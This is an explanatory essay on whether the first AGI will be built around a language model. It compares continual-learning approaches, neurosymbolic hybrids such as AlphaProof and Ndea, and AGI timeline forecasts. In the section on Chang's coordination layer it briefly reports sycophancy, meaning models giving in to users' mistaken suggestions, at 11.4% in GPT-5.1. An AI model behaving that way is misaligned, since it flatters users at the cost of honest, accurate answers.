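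A future agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, so it could take steps whose benefits appear only months later. It would also learn from the consequences of its actions. At present, a human rater often scores a system's advice before anyone has followed it. A rater who reads a cake recipe can reward only what looks good to her. If the reward depended on whether people enjoyed the cake, the system could learn to suggest a recipe she would have rejected. Exam results, heart rate or the measured strength of a material could also serve as rewards. A separate network would select and combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct that network over time.

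Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

Outside mathematics, many rewards arrive late. A company's founder may wait ten years to find out whether she has succeeded, and a single number after ten years is very little to learn from. Sutton's answer in the interview was temporal difference learning, which he invented. The system learns a value function V, an estimate of the future reward from each situation, and treats changes in the estimate as feedback:

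$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here s is the situation, r is any immediate reward, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose signing the first customer raises the founder's chance of success from 2% to 3%. If success is worth 1 and there is no discount, δ is 0.01, and whatever she did to win the customer immediately gets a little credit. This works only if the estimates of her chances are roughly right, and they are hard to get right in a new kind of business.

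Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is a powerful enough foundation, which easily fits the broad claim. Their view could also be compatible with the narrow claim, since they count RL on language models among the first signs of the transition and allow a language model to help an agent plan. Their statement that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing" looks weaker after the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. That year's mathematical results fit their forecast that RL would take models beyond existing human knowledge.

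### Sutton's objection to starting from text

Sutton was more critical of language models in the interview than in the joint essay. He argued that a language model learns what a person did in a given situation but never learns whether it was the right thing to do. In his view, no action can count as right for the model because it has no goal. He also said that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that it does not change when something unexpected happens.

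Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton replied that the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts, so the prediction has no effect on the world. The following month, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel answered that imitation is just RL with an episode one token long. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of p, picks a token at random according to its probabilities, and scores one point for a match. On average, RL then moves the parameters in the direction

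$$p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

while pretraining uses the same expression without the first p. The direction is the same, but when p is 0.02, pretraining's step is 50 times as large. This doesn't answer Sutton's objection, though, because the text continues in the same way whatever the model guesses.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a better answer to Sutton. A model that practises proving theorems has a goal and gets feedback on whether it reached that goal. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, which he sees as working out the consequences of assumptions, but said that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. So the Riemann proof, 14 months later, is not evidence against his view.

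Sutton's strongest argument is what he calls the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning how one company works and what its particular clients like, and no training set can include all of that. Sutton thinks a system should learn such things while it is in use, by changing its network's weights, the parameters that multiply the network's inputs.

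Sutton also criticises deep learning as a whole. Gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but he says that nothing in it favours a solution that generalises well. In his view, when a network does generalise, it is because researchers kept adjusting their methods until it did. In the toy model, every value of w₂ solves the new example, and gradient descent keeps the value it started with. The taxi networks that failed after a few detours illustrate his point. But the Othello network made legal moves after openings that researchers had removed from its training data, so his claim is too strong as a general rule.

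If the remedy were an algorithm that replaced gradient descent, the broad claim would be false. Sutton doesn't clearly ask for such a replacement. He admires AlphaZero, a neural network trained by gradient descent. An algorithm that steered gradient descent toward better solutions would be compatible with the broad claim. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors along the lines Sutton describes. In that case, the narrow claim would be true even if Sutton is right about which method is better in the long run.

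### Sutskever's and Hassabis's missing pieces

Ilya Sutskever co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. He predicts that scaling models up another 100-fold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do.

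Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first. High benchmark scores don't refute this, because more practice can also raise them. Little is known about the work of his company, Safe Superintelligence, so his remedy could be a better way to train language models or something different. A return to research need not hurt language models, as OpenAI credits both research and computing for its faster progress in 2026.

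Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and he counts continual learning and learning from a few examples among the gaps. Kahn reports that in January 2026 Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. His standard for AGI includes the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists, and he considers proposing a breakthrough conjecture much harder than solving existing problems.

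### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and he expects a future kind of AI to use something like it. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) says he thinks language models lack "real" continual learning, which keeps building new knowledge on earlier new knowledge, even when there is no expert to copy. AlphaZero learns this way over a million games against itself, and so does a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by the age of 35, through 20 years of learning that no set of notes could replace.

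Byrnes imagines that developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books. A transformer calculates each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and within that pass, information can't travel from a later layer back to an earlier one. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to work through this whole chain in one pass, then do it again for the next token.

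One commenter replied that a model can write down what it has worked out, in words that its early layers can use immediately, and that RL could train it to write such explanations. Byrnes answered that the explanations only add pages to the textbook, which the model must still read without understanding the subject. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires learning a subject this deeply, since the field's main concepts are already in the training data.

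Nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are guessing. In March 2026, Byrnes could also cite an apparent agreement among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. The disputed OpenAI paper that may build a new theory is a possible counterexample. Byrnes does not claim that this argument alone rules out language models scaling to superintelligence, though he expects a different kind of AI to reach it.

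Byrnes's view is harder to reconcile with the broad claim than Sutton's is, because the brain's algorithm may not resemble gradient descent. But AlphaZero and DeepMind's Atari-playing network, two of Byrnes's main examples of real continual learning, are neural networks trained by gradient descent. The table shows what each view would mean for the two claims if it were right.

| View | What would have to change | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
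|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton, 2025 | The source of data and rewards | Could be true | True |
| Sutton's interview, 2025 | Text pretraining, and how networks generalise | False, unless language models get there first | Probably true |
| Sutskever, 2025 | How models generalise, by an undisclosed method | Uncertain | Probably true |
| Hassabis, 2026 | One or two major additions | Could be true | Probably true |
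| Byrnes, 2026 | The learning algorithm itself | False | Uncertain |

### Notes, long contexts and repeated fine-tuning

Most researchers are trying something less drastic. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text a model has available when it answers. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A long job produces more text than that, so the model also has to keep notes and summaries.

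*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using their notes and finding information in long contexts. Some models use notes better than others. When the notes included an irrelevant one about an apple, Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. Notes work well for facts, such as which client dislikes phone calls. They help less with skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing from a client's emails that a deal is about to fall through.

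In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues still described models whose parameters stay fixed after training, so Douglas's prediction looks right only if notes and long contexts count as a satisfying solution.

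Experiments on changing the weights have made progress, but on a small scale. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta trained a language model on new facts and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. When they updated only the memory slots most specific to the new facts, the model learned the facts equally well and its score fell by 11%. If every update did the same damage, six updates would still halve the score. To keep 95% of its old ability after a year of weekly updates, a model could lose only about 0.1% each time.

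*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses what a model can learn from its context to train its weights. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student gets only the task. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each point in that answer toward the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, the updates tend to disturb its other abilities less than copying the expert's words would. In tests of new skills and new knowledge, models trained this way learned more and forgot less than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

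A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed to an even quicker method, Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. A separate network generates the small addition to the weights without a long training run. These additions have limited room for new knowledge. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical addition has about 65,000 adjustable values, compared with 16.8 million in the table. Byrnes replied that such ideas are not continual learning in his sense. Another commenter asked whether much larger additions might qualify.

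His thought experiment also shows a possible limit of self-distillation. If a model can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context, the teacher, which has the textbook, will do little better than the student, which doesn't, and training the student to match it will add almost nothing. The method should work best for knowledge close to what the model already has. That probably includes most of what a new employee learns in her first months, but not what it takes to found a new science.

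Developers can also let the next model learn from the last one's experience. A million copies that each work for a week accumulate about 19,000 years of experience, and their successor can train on the useful parts. Sutton himself thinks copying what one system has learned into the next would be a huge saving compared with how humans learn, where each child has to start from scratch. Training a shared model this way suits general skills better than one company's habits and secrets, which the company may not want in a model that everyone uses.

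Byrnes argues that if repeated fine-tuning did work, the continual learning would come from the program that collects the data and runs gradient descent, not from imitating text. That may be true, but it would not refute the narrow claim, because a pretrained language model would still be the core of the system. Many researchers are already working on ways to update such models.

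## Hybrids of neural networks with symbolic programs

A hybrid combines a neural network with ordinary code that solves part of the problem by applying explicit rules to symbols, as a calculator or a proof checker does. Marcus and François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep learning software Keras, both expect AGI to need such a design. It is hard to say what their forecasts imply for the broad and narrow claims, because the core test can be inconclusive when neither the network nor the code works alone.

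### Three questions to ask about a hybrid

Three questions help to place such a system:

1. Which part holds the knowledge?
2. Which part does the search, meaning that it generates possible solutions and chooses among them?
3. Did people design the symbolic part for the domain, or did the network write it itself?

Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984, is an almost purely symbolic system. According to Scientific American, it holds more than 25 million axioms, such as "a daughter is a child", and an inference engine draws conclusions from them. If a descendant of Cyc became the first AGI, it would refute both claims, because its knowledge and search would both be outside any neural network. This looks unlikely, because such rules lose accuracy when a subject has many exceptions, as the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling points out, and common sense has many exceptions.

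In a system by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao, a neural network recognises the objects in a picture, and a symbolic algorithm then works out relations between them, such as whether a rubber ball is behind a green cube. Mao says that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needs a tenth of that, and reaches 92% with 7,000. It needs fewer examples because the network doesn't have to learn the relations from data. But a person had to supply the rules for reasoning about those relations, and would have to supply others for different kinds of questions, such as why somebody left the ball there.

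Who designs the symbolic part matters for AGI because a general system can't depend on people to write new rules for each new job. Sutton told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection is strong against rules that experts write for one domain, but much weaker against code that a network writes as needed.

### How program synthesis works

Program synthesis solves a problem by searching for a program that produces the required outputs. Suppose that in a puzzle, the list [3, 1, 2] becomes [4, 6], and [5, 2, 4, 1] becomes [4, 8, 10]. The task is to work out what [7, 3, 9] becomes. The search uses a small language with ten operations, including sorting a list in ascending order, reversing it, doubling every number, and dropping the first or second item. It runs each candidate program on the examples and rejects any that gives a wrong output.

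| Candidate program | Output for [3, 1, 2] | Output for [5, 2, 4, 1] | Fits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, double | [2, 4, 6] | [2, 4, 8, 10] | No |
| Drop first, sort, double | [2, 4] | [2, 4, 8] | No |
| Reverse, drop second, double | [4, 6] | [2, 4, 10] | No |
| Sort, drop first, double | [4, 6] | [4, 8, 10] | Yes |

The program that fits both examples turns [7, 3, 9] into [14, 18]. But a program that only stored the two correct outputs would also fit the examples, and it would be useless for any other list. Program synthesis therefore usually favours short programs, which have little room to store answers.

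The main difficulty is the number of candidate programs. Ten operations give 1,000 programs of three steps, but 10 billion programs of ten steps. A neural network trained on solved puzzles can help by estimating which operations are likely. In this puzzle, each output is one item shorter than its input, contains only even numbers and is in ascending order, which suggests dropping, doubling and sorting. If the network narrowed each of ten steps to two operations, only 1,024 programs would remain. But if it kept the right operation 95% of the time at each step, the correct program would be among them only about 60% of the time. Trying the likely programs first, without discarding the others, is safer.

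People usually design the language of operations, which builds in knowledge of the domain. *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, by Ellis, Morales and colleagues, describes EC2, an algorithm that instead learns its own language while it trains a network to search for programs in it. If many solutions contained "sort, drop first", for example, such a system could store the pair as one new operation. Programs that use it would become one step shorter, and the search for them would cover about a tenth as many candidates.

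### Chollet's case for joining the two

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets" and argues that they struggle to adapt to anything new. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* reports that Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. Pattern recognition finds things that look alike, as when a network recognises a breed of dog from an unfamiliar angle. Rule-based reasoning finds things that have the same structure even if they look different, such as sorting playing cards and sorting invoices, which can follow the same procedure. Chollet thinks that deep learning is good at pattern recognition but often fails at rule-based reasoning, and that real intelligence needs both.

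In the system he proposes, deep learning extracts reusable pieces of program from large datasets and stores them in a shared library. When a new problem arrives, a network suggests promising pieces and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. The system then adds useful new pieces to the library, so later searches can use them.

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test for this kind of adaptability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, usually three, and the solver must produce the output grid for a new input. People find most of the puzzles easy, but the language models of the early 2020s did very badly. Chollet saw this as evidence that the models were not creating new programs to suit new tasks.

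### Sampling programs from GPT-4o

Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, challenged this view with a simple method. For each puzzle, he had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, write about 5,000 Python programs. He then picked the 12 most promising, showed the model what each one produced, and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. Ordinary code ran the programs on the examples and took a majority vote among those that got every example right. The method allowed three answers per puzzle and solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles, compared with an earlier best of 34% on a similarly difficult set. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, credits him with 43% for a version that used 2,048 programs per puzzle. Later reasoning models scored far higher.

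The method depended heavily on the amount of sampling. Each time the number of programs doubled, it solved about three more puzzles in a hundred. Corrections raised the score from 37% to 50%, a gain that would otherwise have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would require about 2 million. People can understand one of these puzzles without considering that many explanations.

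The search worked only because the programs GPT-4o proposed were much better than random ones. Greenblatt pointed out that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work, and concluded that the model was learning something from the examples in its prompt. Chollet could equally claim the result for program synthesis, since a network proposed programs and a discrete check selected among them. Both can be right about how the system works, but the language model is still its core, because any programmer could write the check in a few lines of code and no simple substitute could have written the candidates. Greenblatt also supplied some knowledge of the domain by spending six days on prompts and better text descriptions of the grids.

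### Ndea and symbolic descent

In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of Zapier, launched a laboratory called Ndea to work on program synthesis guided by deep learning. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* quotes Chollet as seeing "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people. According to the announcement on Ndea's website, every frontier laboratory is starting to explore program synthesis, but most consider it a small component of AGI, while Ndea considers it as important as deep learning. If the two were equally important in the first AGI, the system would have two cores, and the broad claim would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

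Chollet has since described a more radical plan. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of a 2026 interview, Ndea wants to replace the networks' parametric curves with the shortest symbolic models that explain the data. This follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the program with the smallest total

$$L(\text{program}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{program})$$

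Both lengths are in bits, and the term on the right is the information still needed to reproduce the data once the program is known. In the list puzzle, each choice among ten operations takes about 3.3 bits, so the correct program takes about 10 bits however many examples there are, while a program that stores the answers gets longer with every example.

Gradient descent can't find a symbolic program, because it needs a slope to follow and no program lies halfway between sorting a list and reversing it. Ndea proposes replacing it with "symbolic descent". Chollet puts the chance of success at around 10–15% and thinks AGI might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines that works on a large knowledge base. If he is right, both claims would be false, even if a network still helped the search by suggesting where to look. Y Combinator's *Ndea* lists a team of 15, which is tiny compared with the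 laboratory's competitors, and Ndea has not yet shown that symbolic descent can learn anything as broad as a language.

### AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Three DeepMind systems divide the work between neural network and symbolic program in very different ways. AlphaGeometry (2024) proves theorems of the kind found in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its symbolic engine applies rules of geometry to a diagram and derives everything it can. If that doesn't produce a proof, a neural network proposes an addition to the diagram, and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the network can add the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner divides the triangle into two triangles with matching sides, and the engine can then finish the proof.

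DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 past Olympiad problems. It solved 25, close to the average for a human gold medallist, while the engine solved 14 without the network. Since the engine alone solved more than half as many problems as the full system, AlphaGeometry is a poor example of a system with a network at its core. The network is also an unusual language model, because it learned to predict tokens in artificial proofs that the engine had helped to generate, rather than in human writing. AlphaGeometry therefore provides little support for the narrow claim and only ambiguous support for the broad one. More computing power alone could not turn it into AGI, because its rules cover only geometry.

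AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton use as evidence for learning from experience, gives the network a much larger role. It starts from a pretrained language model, which proposes steps in Lean and estimates which approaches are promising. A tree search explores these approaches, Lean rejects invalid steps, and RL trains the network on successful proofs. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, although people had first translated the problems into formal language and some solutions took days.

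People designed Lean for mathematics in general, and it can't supply the ideas for a proof. Most of AlphaProof's knowledge of how to prove things is in its network. A general successor would fit both claims if the pretrained language model remained that important, but one that learned only from its own proofs would fit only the broad claim. Most work outside mathematics has no checker as reliable as Lean, so it is unclear how widely this design could be used.

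AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for better algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. Gemini language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and an evolutionary procedure keeps good versions to use in later prompts. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

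In AlphaEvolve, language models write the symbolic programs, so it fits the narrow claim better than AlphaGeometry does. The evolutionary procedure matters too, but it is fairly simple and contains no knowledge of matrices or data centres. AlphaEvolve depends on people mainly to write a scoring program for each problem. That restricts it to work in which a computer can measure success, which is also where RL works best.

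### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus has called for hybrids since the early 1990s. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argues that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, and that symbolic systems have the opposite strengths. For example, a program for y = 3x + 2 gives the right answer for any x, including numbers not in any training data. He also wants representations in which "horse rides astronaut" systematically differs from "astronaut rides horse", and databases that distinguish individuals from kinds. In 2001 he predicted that networks without such databases would overgeneralise, and he considers the false statements of today's chatbots an example.

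Marcus bases his claim of vindication on the fact that language models do better with symbolic tools. OpenAI's o3 could write and run Python code, and xAI's Grok 4 scored much higher on a very hard exam with tools than without. Marcus also cites the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move would get all 255 right only about 8% of the time. Apple researchers found that models broke down at about this size when they couldn't use code. A few lines of code can solve the puzzle for any number of discs, and another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 write code.

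Marcus extended the argument to Claude Code after its source code leaked. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which he considers classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But the length of a component doesn't show how much it contributes. The same code connected to GPT-2 would be almost useless for programming. Claude could still write programs with a much simpler loop around it, though probably less reliably. Marcus would need a comparison of this kind to show that the symbolic code matters more than the model.

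The narrow claim allows tools, so it still covers a language model that writes and runs code. A year before Marcus's essay, Greenblatt similarly forecast that scaled language models would solve harder tasks if they had appropriate tools and scaffolding, the software around a model. In the forum thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an anonymous commenter joked that by Marcus's standard, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. The joke is a little unfair to Marcus, because he was right that symbolic tools would prove valuable, while Hinton, the neural network pioneer, ridiculed hybrids in 2018 by comparing them to adding electricity to a petrol engine.

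But Marcus's evidence about tools doesn't support his further claim that leaving language models at the core "may be a mistake" and that attaching a code interpreter to one may not lead to AGI. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports a more relevant study from Tufts University, in which a hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the best robot policy built on a language model. On a four-block version that it had not seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the policies never did. The hybrid also used far less energy.

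These results suggest that a symbolic planner generalises better than a network that outputs movements directly. They don't show that the planner would beat a language model that could write its own planning program. Marcus cautions that the Tufts system is purpose-built, and that a general one would have to work out what each task requires. At present, the most general way to get a suitable program for an unfamiliar problem is to describe the problem to a language model and ask it to write one.

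### A coordination layer over a language model

The position paper *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) proposes a hybrid with a control system on top of a language model. Chang accepts LeCun's view that language models only do fast, automatic pattern completion, but argues that slower, deliberate reasoning needs a large store of patterns to work on. In Chang's view, the missing part is a control layer that would select the context that makes the model apply the right pattern, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, record commitments so that the system can reverse them, and decide when several cooperating models should agree, revise or refuse.

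Chang illustrates the importance of context with subtraction. When a prompt contains the examples "7 − 4 = 11" and "5 − 2 = 7", every frontier model he tested answered 11 to "8 − 3", treating the minus sign as a plus. In his theory, a model follows whichever rule has the higher score

$$S = \rho_d - d_r - \gamma \log k$$

Here ρ_d measures how strongly the context supports the rule, d_r measures how unstable the answer is under small changes, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the penalty for adding more. Suppose that ordinary subtraction scores 0.3 and γ is 0.1. If two examples give the new rule a ρ_d of 0.9 and a d_r of 0.2, it scores about 0.63, so the model should follow the new rule. If 100 examples raised ρ_d only to 0.95, with d_r unchanged, the score would fall to about 0.29 and the model should return to ordinary subtraction. It would be strange for a model to stop using a rule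 after 100 consistent examples, so this prediction is worth testing, although it depends on the value of γ.

Chang's evidence that better models won't remove the need for this layer is less convincing. He reports that sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken suggestion, rose with capability across the GPT-5 series and reached 11.4% in GPT-5.1. That is a fault, but people who reason deliberately also give in to pressure. He thinks even models trained by RL to reason at length produce only fluent imitations of deliberation. The Riemann proof makes this harder to believe, though Chang could reply that Lean and a human mathematician coordinated the work.

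Chang's conclusion is much closer to the narrow claim than his criticism of language models suggests. He writes that the path to AGI runs "through LLMs, not around them". Many researchers already work on checking, memory and cooperation between models, all of which leave the pretrained model in place, so the layer he proposes would count as an ordinary add-on. Liao and colleagues reach a similar position by arguing for specialised agents, but Chang thinks groups of agents often become chaotic without stronger control.

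### Which claim each hybrid supports

The table shows how the three questions apply to these systems and what would follow if the first AGI were a much more capable system with the same division of work.

| System | Where the knowledge is | What does the search | Who or what made the symbolic part | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's ARC method | Language model | Model proposes, simple code checks | The model | Both claims true |
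| Claude Code | Language model | Mostly the model | People wrote the harness, the model writes code for the task | Both true |
| AlphaEvolve | Language model | Model and evolutionary procedure | The model, with a scoring program from people | Both true |
| AlphaProof | Pretrained language model, then RL | Tree search guided by the network | People, for all of mathematics | Both true |
| Chang's coordination layer | Language model | Several models under a controller | People, for any domain | Both true |
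| AlphaGo | Networks trained on Go | Tree search guided by the networks | People, for Go | Only the broad claim true |
| AlphaGeometry | Network and engine | Network and engine | People, for geometry | Narrow false, broad unclear |
| Chollet's library design | Network and library | Symbolic search guided by a network | The system itself | Narrow probably false, broad unclear |
| Ndea's symbolic models | Symbolic programs | Symbolic descent | The system itself | Both false |
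| Cyc | Axioms | Inference engine | People, for common sense | Both false |

Chollet's library design is hard to classify because he has not specified the network. If the network were a language model that wrote most of the library, the narrow claim could still be true. The classification of a hybrid usually depends most on which part holds the knowledge. Search can be essential to a system and still be easy to replace, as in Greenblatt's method, but nobody has a simple substitute for what a large network has learned.

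The answers can also change while a system is running. Suppose a language model writes a chess engine and then lets it play. The engine chooses every move, so it is the core of the chess player. But if the whole system can also write a tax program and a bridge simulation, its general ability comes from the language model. The narrow claim would fail only if the model wrote a program that could learn new jobs without it, and that program became the first AGI. If that program contained no neural network, it would refute both claims, even though a language model had written it.

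## What each claim implies for AGI timelines

If the narrow claim is true, an early version of the first AGI's core already exists, and a forecaster can extend the trends in its performance. If only the broad claim is true, she has to estimate how long researchers will take to find a better kind of network, and then how long engineers will take to scale it up. She has much less data for those estimates, so her forecast should be more uncertain, but not necessarily much later.

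### Forecasts that extend trends in language models

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies mainly on METR's time horizons. The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, defined as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

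By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project saw large weaknesses in this method, partly because it is unclear what horizon would correspond to an automated coder. It added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at such companies. In the simple version of the uplift method, the uplift minus one doubles at a fixed interval. The number of months until an automated coder arrives is then

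$$d\,\log_2\frac{u_{\text{coder}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

where d is the doubling time in months, u_now is the present uplift and u_coder is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's medians are 5 months, 2 and 20, which give about 21 months, or the first half of 2028.

The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the wait would be 33 months. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 4, with the doubling time of about 3.5 months that the surveys suggest, the wait would be 9 months. However, employees may well overestimate how much their own product helps them.

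All three measures gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. However, its members chose many of the inputs by judgement, and all three measures track how well language models program or sell. They don't measure whether the same models can learn an unfamiliar job over several months. If the narrow claim is false, an automated coder could still arrive in 2028, and AGI many years later. The forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown could delay the milestone without making either claim less likely.

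### Forecasts that leave the method open

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model did not depend on language models. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, the model projects when the available computing will match an anchor, typically an estimate of the brain's computational capacity. It gave a median of around 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model fits an optimistic form of the broad claim, because it assumes that enough computing will produce transformative AI and adds no delay for finding a missing idea. A halt in language model progress would not by itself change the anchor. Modest changes to the biological estimates can move the result by decades, and analyses with newer trend data put the central date for such models at around 2030.

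The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when AGI would arrive without specifying the method used to build it. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions, was 2047.

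Those years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, which is only an approximation.)

The panel was evidently not extending recent trends. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. During the survey, METR published a measurement of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than half a year. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown or had not taken the latest data into account. Their late AGI dates may reflect doubts about language models, caution about trends in general, or the strict definition of AGI.

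LeCun, who rejects the narrow claim, has given much earlier dates than this panel. Sarma and colleagues quote his statement of October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". A decade from then is 2034, but he added that the distribution has a long tail, so it could take much longer. In June 2026, according to Observer, he said there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", but gave no new date. His dates are fairly early because he thinks he already has the main idea for a successor, so he is mostly forecasting how long it will take to make that idea work.

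| Forecast | What it dates | Date | Claim it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median around 2050 | Broad |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Narrow, as far as it concerns coding |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Narrow, as far as it concerns coding |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI by a demanding definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Neither in particular |
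| LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, with a long tail | Broad, without the narrow |

### A rule for how long to wait

Most people who reject the narrow claim don't have a particular successor in mind. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long one might take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Transformers and language models are nine years old, so he expects an equally revolutionary idea in about nine more years. For an idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects a wait of sixteen years.

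The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in an approach's time as the leader. Suppose that it has led for t years. It will go on leading for more than s years only if the time so far is less than t/(t + s) of the total. If every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then

$$P(\text{no successor within } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

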